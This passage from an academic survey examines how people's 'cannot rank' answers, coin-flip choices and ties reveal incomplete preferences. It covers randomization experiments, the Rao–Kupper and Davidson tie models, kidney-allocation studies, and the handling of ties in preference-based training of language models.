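These people were judging their own lives, which they presumably knew well. A rater who must choose which of two strangers gets a kidney has more reason to answer "I cannot rank them" because the descriptions are short. The rater may also give that answer to avoid responsibility for the patient who loses, and careful thought and a slow response would not rule out that motive. One way to check for it is to include pairs in which one patient has the stronger claim on every feature. Raters who just want to avoid deciding should refuse to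 rank these pairs too, while raters who use the answer only for conflicting claims should rank them.

The analyst must also decide how to treat these answers. Burone and Decancq estimated what income, combined with perfect health and social relations, each person would find as good as their present life. For people who answered "Don't know", they got a range instead of a single figure. When they used the bottom of each range to identify the worst-off tenth of the sample, two-thirds of that group had answered "Don't know", and many were there because their ranges were wide, not because their incomes were low. When they used the top of each range, only 42 percent of the original group remained in the worst-off tenth.

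## Choosing to randomize and reporting ranges

People who change their answer to a repeated question may be making errors if they have forgotten the question, but if they knew it would be repeated, they may be changing their answer on purpose. Economists call this intentional variation deliberate randomization, a term that also includes choosing to leave a decision to chance.

### Repeats that people know about

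In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) repeated the same questions in two ways. Some repeats were far apart and unannounced, as in the earlier studies. Others came in a row, after the experimenters had told participants that the question would be repeated. Their later overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), reports that 71 percent of participants gave different answers even when the repeats came in a row. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) puts the figure for distant repeats at 90 percent. People who switched answers in one setting tended to switch in the other.

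Almost all the switching occurred on what Agranov and Ortoleva call "hard" questions, where neither option was clearly better. Random clicking would have produced switching on the easy questions as well. Random-utility errors are harder to rule out, because they also affect close pairs most. But those errors would have to change within seconds, even though people could see that the question was the same and could repeat their answer. The announcement may also have led some people to think that the experimenters wanted varied answers.

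People differ in how often they randomize. By Adeney's account, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found that 17 percent of participants never varied their answers to consecutive repeats and 52 percent always did. Adeney also describes an experiment by Rehbeck and Stelnicki in which people could randomize between a larger and a smaller amount of money. More than 70 percent of the mixtures gave the smaller amount some chance. Willingness to randomize therefore does not by itself show that a choice was difficult.

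### Reasons to mix

Suppose an experimenter asks someone to choose between A and B ten times, then gives them their choice from one of the ten rounds, picked at random. Someone who chooses A five times and B five times has in effect chosen a coin toss between them. If A is worth 6 to this person and B is worth 5, the coin toss is worth 5.5 under expected-utility theory, so they should choose A every time. Mixing lowers expected utility unless A and B are worth the same, in which case any mixture is equally good.

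Other people may prefer the coin toss to either option. Suppose a rater sees two reasonable ways to value A and B. In one, A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, and in the other the values are reversed. If the rater is cautious and judges each choice by its worst case, A and B are each worth 4 and the coin toss is worth 7. This rater has a complete ranking, with the coin toss at the top. Economists call such preferences convex, meaning that if two options are each at least as good as a third, so is any mixture of them.

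A rater who ranks options only when both valuations agree cannot rank A against B, or the coin toss against either one. They may still toss the coin because they have to answer. The cautious rater holds the same two valuations and differs only in having a rule for combining them. Halevy and colleagues credit Agranov and Ortoleva with observing that some convex models can be derived as cautious ways of completing an incomplete ranking.

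The table shows what each explanation predicts if the experimenter improves A in steps and offers a coin toss at every step.

| What the rater has | When the rater chooses the coin toss | Would pay a small fee for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict preference with random error | by mistake, mostly near the tie | no |
| Indifference at one point | at that point only | no |
| Convex preferences | possibly over a range | yes, where it is strictly best |
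| Incomparability | possibly over a range | no clear reason to |

A wide range of coin tosses thus counts against a single point of indifference, but it leaves both convex preferences and incomparability as explanations.

### Bets on an urn with unknown contents

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, gave people 21 choices between two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls. Participants picked a winning colour and earned €15 if a ball of that colour came out. Across the 21 choices, the first urn went from all red to all black in steps of five balls. A colleague had filled the second urn, and nobody else knew its contents. Participants could choose either urn or answer "I am indifferent between the two urns", which left the choice to a fair random device.

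Someone who thinks the unknown urn has a 40 percent chance of winning should be indifferent only when the known urn has 40 winning balls. In Bewley's model, someone who finds any chance from 30 to 60 percent reasonable cannot rank the unknown urn against known urns with 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 winning balls. This person could answer "indifferent" five times. About half of the participants gave that answer more than once.

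Cettolin and Riedl then replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment. Participants rarely answered "indifferent" more than once, which suggests that the repeated answers in the first experiment were not just mistakes or a general inability to notice small differences. Cettolin and Riedl also estimated how each participant weighted probabilities, since someone who barely distinguishes 40 percent from 50 percent might call several choices equal, but this effect was too weak to explain the results.

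The 2015 version presented the repeated answers as inconsistent with complete preferences. The published article, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), makes the narrower claim that about half the participants made choices inconsistent with completeness and Certainty Independence together. Under this second axiom, mixing two bets with the same known lottery never changes which bet is better. For example, a cautious participant who believes the unknown urn's chance of winning is between 30 and 60 percent values it at 30 percent. A coin toss between that urn and a known 40 percent urn has a worst case of 35 percent, so the participant prefers the known urn to the coin toss. Without the axiom, a participant with complete preferences could like the coin toss best for a range of known urns.

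A further experiment tested whether participants chose the coin toss because they strictly preferred it to both urns, by measuring how much they would pay to randomize. Participants with that preference should have been willing to pay something. Cettolin and Riedl treated an unwillingness to pay anything as a sign of incomplete preferences. But someone who strictly preferred to randomize might also decline to pay, either because they could toss a coin in their head for free or because the benefit was smaller than the smallest fee.

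*Revealed preferences under uncertainty* also reports that about half of people made choices that fit a generalization of Bewley's model. Someone with a complete ranking that violates Certainty Independence could also fit that model, so the true share with incomplete preferences could be lower. Adeney's review reports that about 16 percent of people behaved in a way that fitted both incomplete preferences and a preference for randomization.

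### Two ranges and a mixture

Halevy and colleagues designed an experiment that needed no fee and in which some answers would contradict nearly every model of complete and convex preferences. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students at the University of Toronto bet on which of two shapes had the larger area. A winning bet paid 30 Canadian dollars. Each round had three questions.

- What chance of winning the prize in a lottery would be as good as a bet on the left shape? Participants could give one number or a range.
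- What chance would be as good as a bet on the right shape? They could again give a range.
- Would they bet on the left shape, on the right shape, or on a mixture with any odds they liked?

If one of the first two questions determined the payment, the computer picked a lottery with a random chance of winning. Participants received the lottery if its chance was above their range and the bet if it was below. If the chance fell inside the range, a coin toss determined which one they received.

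Suppose a participant reports a range of 45 to 55 percent for each shape and mixes the two bets evenly. No complete and convex ranking can produce these answers, even though they look like a sensible way to express doubt.

1. The range for the left shape goes up to 55 percent. The participant therefore accepts a coin toss between the left bet and a 55 percent lottery when they could have had the lottery for certain. If their preferences are complete, the coin toss must be at least as good as the lottery.
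2. The same is true of a coin toss between the right bet and a 55 percent lottery.
3. By convexity, an even mixture of these two coin tosses is also at least as good as the 55 percent lottery.
4. The mixture gives the participant the lottery half the time, the left bet a quarter of the time and the right bet a quarter of the time. One of the two bets must win, so the total chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.25 = 0.525.

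The participant would then have to consider a 52.5 percent chance of the prize at least as good as a 55 percent chance. For someone with incomplete preferences, the argument fails at the first step, because a person who can't rank the coin toss against the lottery may accept the toss without considering it as good.

In general, if uL and uR are the upper ends of the two ranges, any complete and convex ranking requires

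min(uL, uR) ≤ ½ × [(uL + uR)/2 + ½].

The proof also uses a weak form of transitivity, which applies only when one option is more likely to win than another whichever shape is larger. The excluded class includes the cautious worst-case rule and most other well-known models of aversion to uncertainty. The contradiction doesn't depend on the even mixture in the example, but answers to the third question can reveal other contradictions. For instance, someone who bets on the right-hand shape for certain should not give it a range that starts below 50 percent.

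The test misses some incomplete preferences. A participant who thinks the left shape has a 60 to 80 percent chance of being larger might report that range for the left, report 20 to 40 percent for the right, and bet on the left. These answers satisfy every condition for the broad class, even though the participant cannot rank the left bet against a 70 percent lottery.

### How often people fell outside the class

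Participants gave a range for at least one shape in 41 percent of rounds. In 43 percent of those rounds, their answers were incompatible with complete and convex preferences. They chose to mix the two bets in 63 percent of all rounds. Halevy and colleagues divided the rounds with mixing as follows.

| Explanation | Share of rounds with a mixture |
| --- | --- |
| Indifference (exactly 50 percent for both shapes) | 32% |
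| Compatible with other complete and convex preferences | 38% |
| Incompatible with complete and convex preferences | 30% |

Incomplete preferences could produce many of the answers in the middle row, so that row is not evidence that people like mixing. Halevy and colleagues therefore regard the 30 percent as a lower bound on incompleteness. They also made several checks, because errors could make the figure too high.

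Small slips of the hand are unlikely to explain most violations. In rounds with a range, the average violation of the inequality was 14 percentage points, and many participants placed their sliders at exactly 50. Fatigue doesn't explain them either. Of the participants who did these rounds in the second half of the session, 74 percent gave incompatible answers at least once, compared with 73 percent overall.

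To check for confusion, the experiment included one round with no picture and two in which the larger shape was easy to see. Among the 114 participants who answered all three perfectly, 62 percent gave incompatible answers at least once in the other rounds, but only 8 percent gave them in five or more rounds, compared with 19 percent of the full sample. Confusion therefore seems to account for some of the repeated violations. A simple liking for randomness is a less likely cause, since 70 percent of participants reported exactly 50 percent for both shapes in the round with no picture.

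The sliders for each shape started at 0 and 100, the widest possible range, so participants who stopped adjusting early would have reported ranges that were too wide, overstating their uncertainty. Those who gave incompatible answers spent slightly longer on the sliders (a median of 40 seconds, compared with 35), so they weren't leaving them untouched, but the starting points could still have influenced them.

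Reporting a range also cost little. The average range was about 27 percentage points wide. Someone whose real estimate was the middle of that range would lose about 27 cents by reporting the range instead, if that question determined the payment. At least 36 questions could determine it, so the expected cost was less than a cent.

Halevy and colleagues found that Bewley's model fitted the ranges well on average. If someone reports 40 to 70 percent for the left shape, the model predicts 30 to 60 percent for the right, so the four ends should average 50 percent. They averaged between 49 and 51 percent in about half of the rounds with a range. The starting positions of the sliders also average 50 percent, which weakens this support for the model.

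### Choosing between a lottery and one's own mixture

Adeney tested the explanations for mixing by letting people choose again after they had made a mixture. In the first part, participants recruited online used a slider to mix two lotteries in any proportion. In the second part, they used the slider again, with one of the original lotteries and their own mixture as the two options.

Suppose someone first mixes 70 percent A with 30 percent B. If they made this mixture because they preferred it to anything else on the slider, they should choose it over A in the second part. If the 70 percent instead reflects a noisy preference for A, they should put more weight on A than on the mixture, because the mixture contains some B. Participants could also skip a question and receive an undisclosed random mixture of the two lotteries. Adeney used skipping as a sign that people were unsure of their preferences,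 and expected those who skipped a question in the first part to skip the related question in the second.

Adeney excluded 224 of the experiment's 900 participants, mostly for failing comprehension questions. In the main version, participants skipped 9 percent of the questions in the first part. In about half of the remaining answers, they put all the weight on one lottery. The next table covers the other half, but only where participants also answered the second question.

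| Pattern | Observed | If second answers were random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose their own mixture (at least 90 percent weight) | 15% | 18% |
| Consistent with a noisy preference | 76% | 69% |
| Neither | 20% | 25% |

Some answers fit both of the first two patterns, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent. Adeney concludes that most mixing comes from noisy preferences and that few people mix because they strictly prefer the mixture.

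There is fairly strong evidence that people don't strictly prefer mixtures, but it depends on them recognizing their own mixtures. When Adeney told another group that their own mixtures would reappear, the share who chose them rose to 24 percent, which was above chance.

The evidence for noisy preferences is weaker than the 76 percent suggests. The reported figures imply that Adeney counted every even mixture in the first part as consistent with a noisy preference, whatever the person did afterwards. These made up about 31 percent of the cases. Of the rest, about 65 percent were consistent, compared with 55 percent expected by chance. But a person might also choose an even mixture if they were indifferent or could not rank the lotteries, so the cases most relevant to incomparability don't help distinguish it from noise.

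Skipping was a poor measure of incomparability. When people skipped a question in the first part, they answered the related question in the second part 76 percent of the time. Some of them may have been unsure only briefly. But people who cannot rank two lotteries may still prefer to set the slider themselves, especially if they dislike leaving the result to an unknown mixture. Adeney acknowledges that skipping probably underestimates uncertainty about preferences. The exclusions also removed 24 people who had skipped every question in one of the two parts, and who may have been the most uncertain.

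### From uncertain bets to conflicts of value

Everyone in the experiment wanted to win the prize, and measuring the two shapes would have shown which was larger. Participants who reported a range lacked information, so even a perfect version of the test would detect uncertain beliefs rather than principled incomparability. By contrast, a rater comparing two kidney patients may know all the relevant facts and still not know how much a year of waiting should count.

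The proof that excludes complete and convex preferences does not carry over to choosing which of two patients gets a kidney. It works because one of the two bets must win, so a coin toss between them has a known 50 percent chance of winning. A coin toss between the patients gives each a 50 percent chance of getting the kidney, but that does not determine how good the toss is compared with giving the kidney to one of them. A rater might even prefer the toss to choosing either patient because it treats them equally. That rater would choose to randomize and could still have a complete ranking of all three options.

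One comparison in the shape experiment resembles a conflict between considerations. Halevy and colleagues showed each participant a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with almost the same areas. People bet on the larger shape about equally often in both cases (58 and 55 percent) but answered differently when asked about their uncertainty.

| Answers | Squares | Rectangles |
| --- | --- | --- |
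| Exactly 50 percent for both shapes | 50% | 18% |
| A range for at least one shape | 32% | 54% |
| Incompatible with complete and convex preferences | 19% | 28% |

People were more likely to give ranges when comparing rectangles than squares, even though the rectangle comparisons were no harder to get right, because judging a rectangle requires weighing height against width, while a square can be judged by one side. The kidney studies had no similar comparison that varied the amount of conflict while keeping closeness the same. But multiplication gives the correct exchange rate between height and width, and no such rule exists for waiting time and years of life.

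Lotteries with known odds are closer to conflicts of value, because no further fact determines how much risk a person should accept. Experiments with these lotteries have produced conflicting results. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) let people randomize between a fixed option and a series of alternatives, such as a sure amount of money and a lottery paying $20 or nothing. Most people randomized in most questions, and over very large ranges of alternatives. Yet when Cettolin and Riedl paired known lotteries with a sure payment, almost nobody chose the random device repeatedly. The wording may explain the difference, since Cettolin and Riedl's participants had to call themselves "indifferent" to get the random device. If so, their results with sure payments are weaker evidence against imprecise tastes.

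In their overview, Agranov and Ortoleva report evidence that people also randomize in choices that affect others, choices over time, and games. They find that people who randomize in one domain tend to do so in others. That correlation could mean that some people have incomplete preferences about many things, or that some just like to randomize.

Ranges may be more useful than coin tosses in moral judgments, because a rater could report the whole unresolved region at once, without a graded series of improvements. The earlier rater with a range of weights had an unresolved region that was symmetrical in years of life but lopsided in years of waiting. Someone who habitually adds a margin on each side of a best guess would probably report symmetrical ranges for both. But a rater who has a definite weight and does not know what it is could also report a lopsided range.

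## Statistical models of ties and abstentions

Answers such as "equal", "I cannot rank them" and "toss a coin" do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, which allows only A or B. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk recommend forced choice because models with ties are harder to fit and usually need more data. That is reasonable for image quality, where people mostly decline to choose because two images look equally good. But when considerations can conflict, an answer other than A or B may be the evidence of incomparability, so analysts need a model of when raters give one.

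### Two ways to add ties to Bradley–Terry

Let Δ = uA − uB be the gap between two options. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain how the two standard models arose. In Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, the rater perceives the gap plus a logistic error. If the perceived difference is larger than a threshold α, the rater picks the option that seems better, and otherwise declares a tie. With F(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and θ = exp(α),

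P(A) = F(Δ − α)

P(B) = F(−Δ − α)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) × P(A) × P(B).

This is Luce's just-noticeable difference with random error added. Equal options tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1).

Davidson's model, from 1970, has no threshold. He began with Luce's choice axiom, which requires P(A)/P(B) to equal exp(Δ), as in Bradley–Terry, even when a tie is possible. He added that the probability of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the other two probabilities, so P(tie) = ν√(P(A) × P(B)). Since the three probabilities must add up to 1,

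P(A) = exp(Δ/2) / S

P(B) = exp(−Δ/2) / S

P(tie) = ν / S, where S = exp(Δ/2) + exp(−Δ/2) + ν.

Chen and colleagues write 2ν where this version has ν, so in their notation equal options tie half the time when ν = 1. The table compares the models when a third of answers about options of equal utility are ties.

| Gap Δ | Ties, Davidson (ν = 1) | Ties, Rao–Kupper (θ = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
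| 2 | 24% | 15% |
| 4 | 12% | 3% |

Duffy and Smith's line experiment is a useful check because the lines differed only in length, so no considerations could conflict. We can estimate the gaps from the forced answers and set both models to match the 19 percent rate of coin tosses on the hardest pair.

| Difference in pixels | Chose the coin toss | Davidson | Rao–Kupper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
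| 7 | 15% | 17% | 15% |
| 11 | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| 20 | 6% | 8% | 3% |
| 30 | 2% | 4% | 1% |

Neither model fits exactly, but closeness alone explains most of the pattern.

### Do abstentions depend on conflict?

In both models, ties depend on the gap and nothing else about the pair, and they are most common when the gap is zero. An analyst who records "I cannot rank them" as a tie therefore assumes that the rater found the options close. We can test this assumption by rearranging the formulas. Davidson's model implies that

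P(tie)² / [P(A) × P(B)] = ν²

for every pair, whatever the gap. The Rao–Kupper model implies that

[(1 − P(A)) / P(A)] × [(1 − P(B)) / P(B)] = θ².

If conflict has an effect of its own, these quantities will be larger for pairs with large opposing considerations. In the two pairs of patients discussed earlier, A leads by 0.5 overall, but the considerations against A are worth 0.5 in one pair and 3.5 in the other. Suppose one rater judges each pair many times and gives these answers.

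| Pair | Names A | Names B | Abstains | Implied ν |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small conflict | 42% | 25% | 33% | 1.0 |
| Large conflict | 25% | 15% | 60% | 3.1 |

The rater names A about five times for every three times they name B in both pairs, so the gap is the same. Closeness cannot explain why ν triples. With more pairs, the analyst can fit

log ν = a + b × conflict

and test whether b is zero. One measure of conflict is the total weight of the considerations that favour the weaker option.

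Extra noise on conflicted pairs would not by itself produce a positive b. In the Rao–Kupper model, doubling the noise while keeping the threshold fixed reduces ties between equal options from 33 to 17 percent, because larger errors push the perceived difference past the threshold more often. But a rater who knows a comparison is difficult may also require a larger difference before choosing. A positive b therefore rules out closeness as the only reason for abstaining, but it doesn't separate incomparability from difficulty.

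The analyst should make this calculation separately for each rater. Suppose ν is 1 for everyone, half the raters favour A by 4, and the other half favour B by 4. The pooled answers are 44 percent A, 44 percent B and 12 percent ties, which implies a ν of only 0.27. Conflicted pairs tend to divide people, so pooling could hide a real effect.

The distances between gambles in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment give some evidence of an effect of conflict, but the experiment did not hold the gap in value fixed.

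### Coin flips between kidney patients

In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues asked 122 people 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants saw each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. One group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney", while the other 60 had to choose a patient. The table shows how many answers went to the patient with more votes on each question, the patient with fewer, and the coin.

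| Group | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | not offered |

People who had to choose between two patients chose the more popular one 83 percent of the time. In the group that could choose a coin flip instead, the more popular patient's share is 77 percent if the coin flips are split evenly between the two patients and 89 percent if they are discarded. Both figures differ significantly from 83 percent (p < 0.01), although this comparison pools everyone's answers and treats each person's 15 answers as independent. If the groups were otherwise alike, the people who wanted to flip a coin would have chosen the more popular patient about 71 percent of the time when forced to choose.

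The results of McElfresh and colleagues' experiment count against the idea that undecided people choose at random when forced to choose, but not against closeness as the reason for their indecision. The researchers conclude that people are not indecisive only when two options are nearly equal, but a model based entirely on closeness predicts the same pattern. For example, a Rao–Kupper rater with θ = 2 and a log-strength gap of 2 who is forced to choose can go by the perceived difference, however small, and will name A 88 percent of the time. Discarding the ties gives 93 percent, and splitting them evenly, as random choice would, gives 86 percent.

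One of their examples shows that people can want a coin flip without any conflict. Two patients who need a kidney are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. They may have thought that one drink was too small a difference to decide the matter, or that both patients deserved an equal chance, and neither reason would make the patients incomparable.

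### Which reasons for indecision fit best

In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues gave two new groups of 132 people 40 randomly generated pairs each, again letting only one group flip a coin. They compared five models of when people choose to flip. In each model, every answer has a score plus a random error, and the person gives the answer with the highest total. The errors follow a distribution that makes the probability of an answer proportional to exp(score).

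| Model | The rater flips a coin when | Score for naming A | Score for the coin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small difference | the patients are close | uA − uB | λ |
| Large difference | the patients are far apart | uA − uB | twice the size of the gap, minus λ |
| Both undesirable | neither has a strong claim | uA | λ |
| Both desirable | both have strong claims | uA | 2 × min(uA, uB) − λ |
| Conflict | neither is ahead on every feature | A's smallest lead on any feature | λ |

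The small-difference model is Davidson's model in another notation, with ν = exp(λ) and Δ equal to twice uA − uB.

McElfresh and colleagues excluded 26 people who never flipped a coin. For each of the other 106, they fitted the models to half of the answers and tested them on the other half. They also fitted a small neural network for comparison. The last column below shows the median log-likelihood on the test answers, converted to a probability per answer. Guessing would give 33 percent.

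| Model | People for whom it fitted best | Probability given to the actual answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small difference | 29 | 43% |
| Both desirable | 22 | 44% |
| Large difference | 11 | 41% |
| Both undesirable | 8 | 41% |
| Conflict | 0 | 39% |
| Neural network | 30 | 32% |

An ordinary logit model or random answering fitted best for the remaining six people. No explanation fits clearly better than the others, and 20 test answers per person provide little evidence for choosing between them. If two models differed for one person by as much as the medians for "small difference" and "both desirable" do, the better model would make that person's 20 answers only 1.5 times as likely as the other would.

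Conflict could still matter despite the conflict model's poor result, because the model defines conflict in an extreme way. With three randomly generated features, one patient will be ahead on all three in only about a quarter of pairs. In the other pairs, even a patient with two large leads and one tiny disadvantage gets a negative score. The result suggests that people do not abstain whenever some feature favors the other patient, but large opposing considerations could still make abstention more likely. Adding the term b × conflict to the small-difference model would test this weaker claim on the same data.

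McElfresh and colleagues found that both difference models beat the ordinary logit model in the group that had to choose. They believe these models also describe forced answers more accurately, but the advantage may come from a limit on the weights. When the coin is not available, the difference models can give log-odds of 2 × (uA − uB), while the logit model gives uA − uB. Because the fitting procedure kept every weight between −1 and 1, the difference models could represent steeper preferences. The small-difference and large-difference models also fitted the forced answers equally well (a median test log-likelihood of −0.47), although they rest on opposite assumptions about indecision. The two desirability models performed about as badly as the logit (−0.56 and −0.55, compared with −0.55). The scale of the scores would explain all these results.

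### Strong and weak opposing priorities

Two papers from July 2026 give conflict a role of its own. In the model that Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, propose, a person has several priorities, with weights that add up to 1. For each pair, the analyst adds up the weighted support for A and, separately, the weighted support for B. The total support is their sum, and the net lead is their difference. The person is

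- indifferent if the total support is below a threshold τr
- conflicted if the total support reaches τr but the net lead is smaller than τκ times the total
- decided otherwise.

Their examples involve a runaway trolley. Someone choosing whether it hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich would be indifferent, while someone choosing between their mother and 1,000 strangers might be conflicted. The next table sets both thresholds to 0.25.

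| Support for A | Support for B | Total | Net lead | State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | indifferent |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.05 | conflicted |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.35 | prefers A |

The indifferent and conflicted people have the same net lead, so a model based only on closeness would predict the same share of ties for both. Once the total support reaches τr, the probabilities are

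P(A) = F(β × (net lead − τκ × total))

P(B) = F(β × (−net lead − τκ × total)),

where a larger β means less noise, and the remaining answers report conflict. This is the Rao–Kupper model with a threshold that grows as the total support grows. With β = 10 and a net lead of 0.05, reports of conflict rise from 29 percent when the total is 0.25 to 71 percent when it is 0.75. The model therefore predicts a positive b in the test above. If τκ is 1, any opposing priority produces conflict, as in ranking by unanimity.

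In this model, a person can be indifferent between options that are not exactly equal. In the table, support for A would have to rise by 0.10 before the indifferent person preferred A, and by about 0.18 before the conflicted person did. A small improvement to A might therefore not make either of them prefer it.

Flanigan and Si tested their model only on simulated people. In one simulation, the researchers learned weights from answers to forced-choice questions as if the answers followed the Bradley–Terry model, but the simulated people used other rules when indifferent or conflicted. The researchers then measured how much worse the learned weights made later decisions, as a share of the difference between the best and worst possible choices.

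| What the simulated person did when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed the most important priority that favoured one side clearly | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Forcing a choice therefore did little harm on average, but it could lead to serious mistakes in particular cases.

In another simulation, people could report that they were indifferent or conflicted. With both thresholds at 0.4, the total error in the learned weights, which can be at most 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. After 100 questions it was 0.014. The error was 0.16 for a learner that used forced choices from people who followed Bradley–Terry perfectly, and 0.34 for one that dropped the undecided answers.

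The simulations favoured the extra answers because the simulated people reported their states accurately apart from noise, the learner knew the form of the response model, and it chose especially informative questions. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might overuse an indecision answer to save effort. In earlier human studies that they cite, McElfresh and colleagues found that people often used the coin-flip answer, and Rosas and colleagues found in 2019 that many people reported conflict while judging sacrificial dilemmas. Neither finding is a test of whether people abstain according to the two thresholds.

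### A model with an explicit incomparability answer

The other July 2026 model comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to behave from numerical rewards. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) consider an expert who compares two examples of behaviour on several objectives, such as speed and safety in driving. The expert can judge the first better, the second better, the two equal, or the two incomparable.

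Let T be the sum of A's leads over B on the d objectives, and let SD be the standard deviation of those leads. The probability of each answer is again proportional to exp(score).

| Answer | Score |
| --- | --- |
| A is better | T/2 |
| B is better | −T/2 |
| Equal | α |
| Incomparable | β + γ × √d × SD |

α and β represent the expert's general tendency to give the last two answers, and γ represents sensitivity to conflict. With one objective and no incomparability answer, this becomes Davidson's model with ν = exp(α). The following probabilities use two objectives, α = 0.69, β = 0 and γ = 0.5.

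| A's leads on the two objectives | A is better | B is better | Equal | Incomparable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| +3 and −3 | 8% | 8% | 16% | 68% |
| +3 and +1 | 64% | 1% | 17% | 18% |

The total lead is zero in the first two rows, but the most common answer changes from "equal" to "incomparable". A weakness of the model is that the standard deviation measures how much the leads differ, not whether they favor different options. Leads of +9 and +1 have the same standard deviation as leads of +4 and −4. Drago and colleagues can guarantee that an option that is better on every objective is more likely to win than to be called incomparable, but only when there are two or three objectives.

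There are also proven limits on what the answers can reveal. If the comparisons are varied enough, the answers identify the total utility of each option. With two objectives, they also identify the separate objectives, but not which is which or how strongly they conflict. An expert with large conflicts and low sensitivity to them gives the same answers as one with small conflicts and high sensitivity. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives can fit the answers equally well. "I cannot rank them" answers could therefore show that a rater's considerations conflict without showing what those considerations are.

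The variety of comparisons needed grows with the number of features. Patients described by eight features would require at least 36 distinct differences between patients. At least one pattern of differences must also appear at two sizes, so that the analyst can separate conflict from a general tendency to answer "incomparable". The best fit can also be hard to find. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model meeting their basic requirements has a convex loss function, so fitting software may stop at an inferior solution.

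Their paper is theoretical and has no human data. They note that experts may answer "incomparable" because information is missing, the question is ambiguous, or their objectives conflict, but they model only conflict. If a rater gave this answer because a patient's description was too short, the model would treat it as a conflict between objectives.

### One button for "equal" and "I cannot rank them"

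Many surveys offer a single button for both indifference and conflict. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, a learner with one shared button did almost as well as a learner with separate buttons. But both learners already had the correct model of how indifference and conflict depend on the features, so they only had to estimate the weights. An analyst testing whether incomparability exists can't assume that model.

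When "equal" and "I cannot rank them" share one button, Davidson's model can still give them separate weights, νE and νI. The probability of pressing the button is (νE + νI)/S, so the data on a pair identify only the sum νE + νI. Suppose two pairs have no overall gap but differ in conflict.

| Pair | νE | νI | "Equal" | "I cannot rank them" | Shared button |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small conflict | 1.0 | 0 | 33% | 0% | 33% |
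| Large conflict | 0.4 | 0.6 | 13% | 20% | 33% |

Raters' reasons for using a shared button can change without changing how often they use it, so a test that finds no effect of conflict on that button can't rule out incomparability. A positive effect is easier to interpret, because more conflict should not make two options seem more equal when the gap between them stays the same. If use of the button rises, "I cannot rank them" responses must have risen by at least as much, unless raters also use the button for other reasons. This is especially likely with a coin-flip answer, which some raters choose because it seems fair.

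### Abstentions as missing data

Dropping abstentions is safe if they occur at random, for example because some raters ran out of time. Answers are missing not at random if their chance of being missing depends on what they would have been, even after accounting for all the recorded data. This happens when raters abstain on close or conflicted pairs. Flanigan and Si warn that in their model an analyst who drops these abstentions may never recover the correct weights, however many questions the rater answers.

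The size of the error depends on why raters abstain. Suppose the true gap is 2 and the analyst fits Bradley–Terry after removing the ties.

| How the analyst treats ties | Estimated gap, Rao–Kupper (θ = 2) | Estimated gap, Davidson (ν = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drops them | 2.52 | 2.00 |
| Splits them evenly between A and B | 1.83 | 1.31 |

Dropping ties causes no error in Davidson's model, because allowing ties does not change the ratio of A answers to B answers. In the Rao–Kupper model, dropping them makes the preference look stronger than it is.

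Splitting the ties makes the preference look weaker in both models. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) proved this for Rao–Kupper raters who pick at random when forced to choose between options they see as tied. In that model, a small gap shrinks by a fraction equal to the square of the tie rate between equal options, so it shrinks by a quarter if equal options tie half the time. But the coin-flip experiment suggests that undecided people lean towards one option when forced to choose. If they always followed the difference they perceived, the forced answers would fit Bradley–Terry exactly and the gap would not shrink.

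Dropping abstentions can do more damage when the rater cannot rank the options. The rater whose weights range from 2 to 8 might name a patient only if that patient is ahead at every weight in the range. Every weight from 2 to 8 then fits all of this rater's remaining answers. An analyst who sees only those answers will find the rater perfectly consistent. The analyst could report a weight of 5 without knowing that the rater also accepts 3 and 7, because the evidence of incomparability was in the discarded abstentions.

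Analysts can also report how much the missing answers could change the result. In McElfresh and colleagues' first study, the more popular patients would have received 62 percent of the answers if every coin flip had gone against them, and 92 percent if every one had gone in their favour. The group that had to choose without a coin flip picked the more popular patients 83 percent of the time, which narrowed this range.

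### Ties in language-model training

Developers of language models have often discarded pairs of responses that raters found similar. For example, the developers of Llama 3 kept only pairs in which one response was rated better or significantly better, as Chen et al. note. In 2024, Chen et al. and Liu et al. used the older tie models to train language models.

Direct preference optimization trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry model in the standard method with the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, so that training on a pair marked as a tie moves the two implied rewards closer together.

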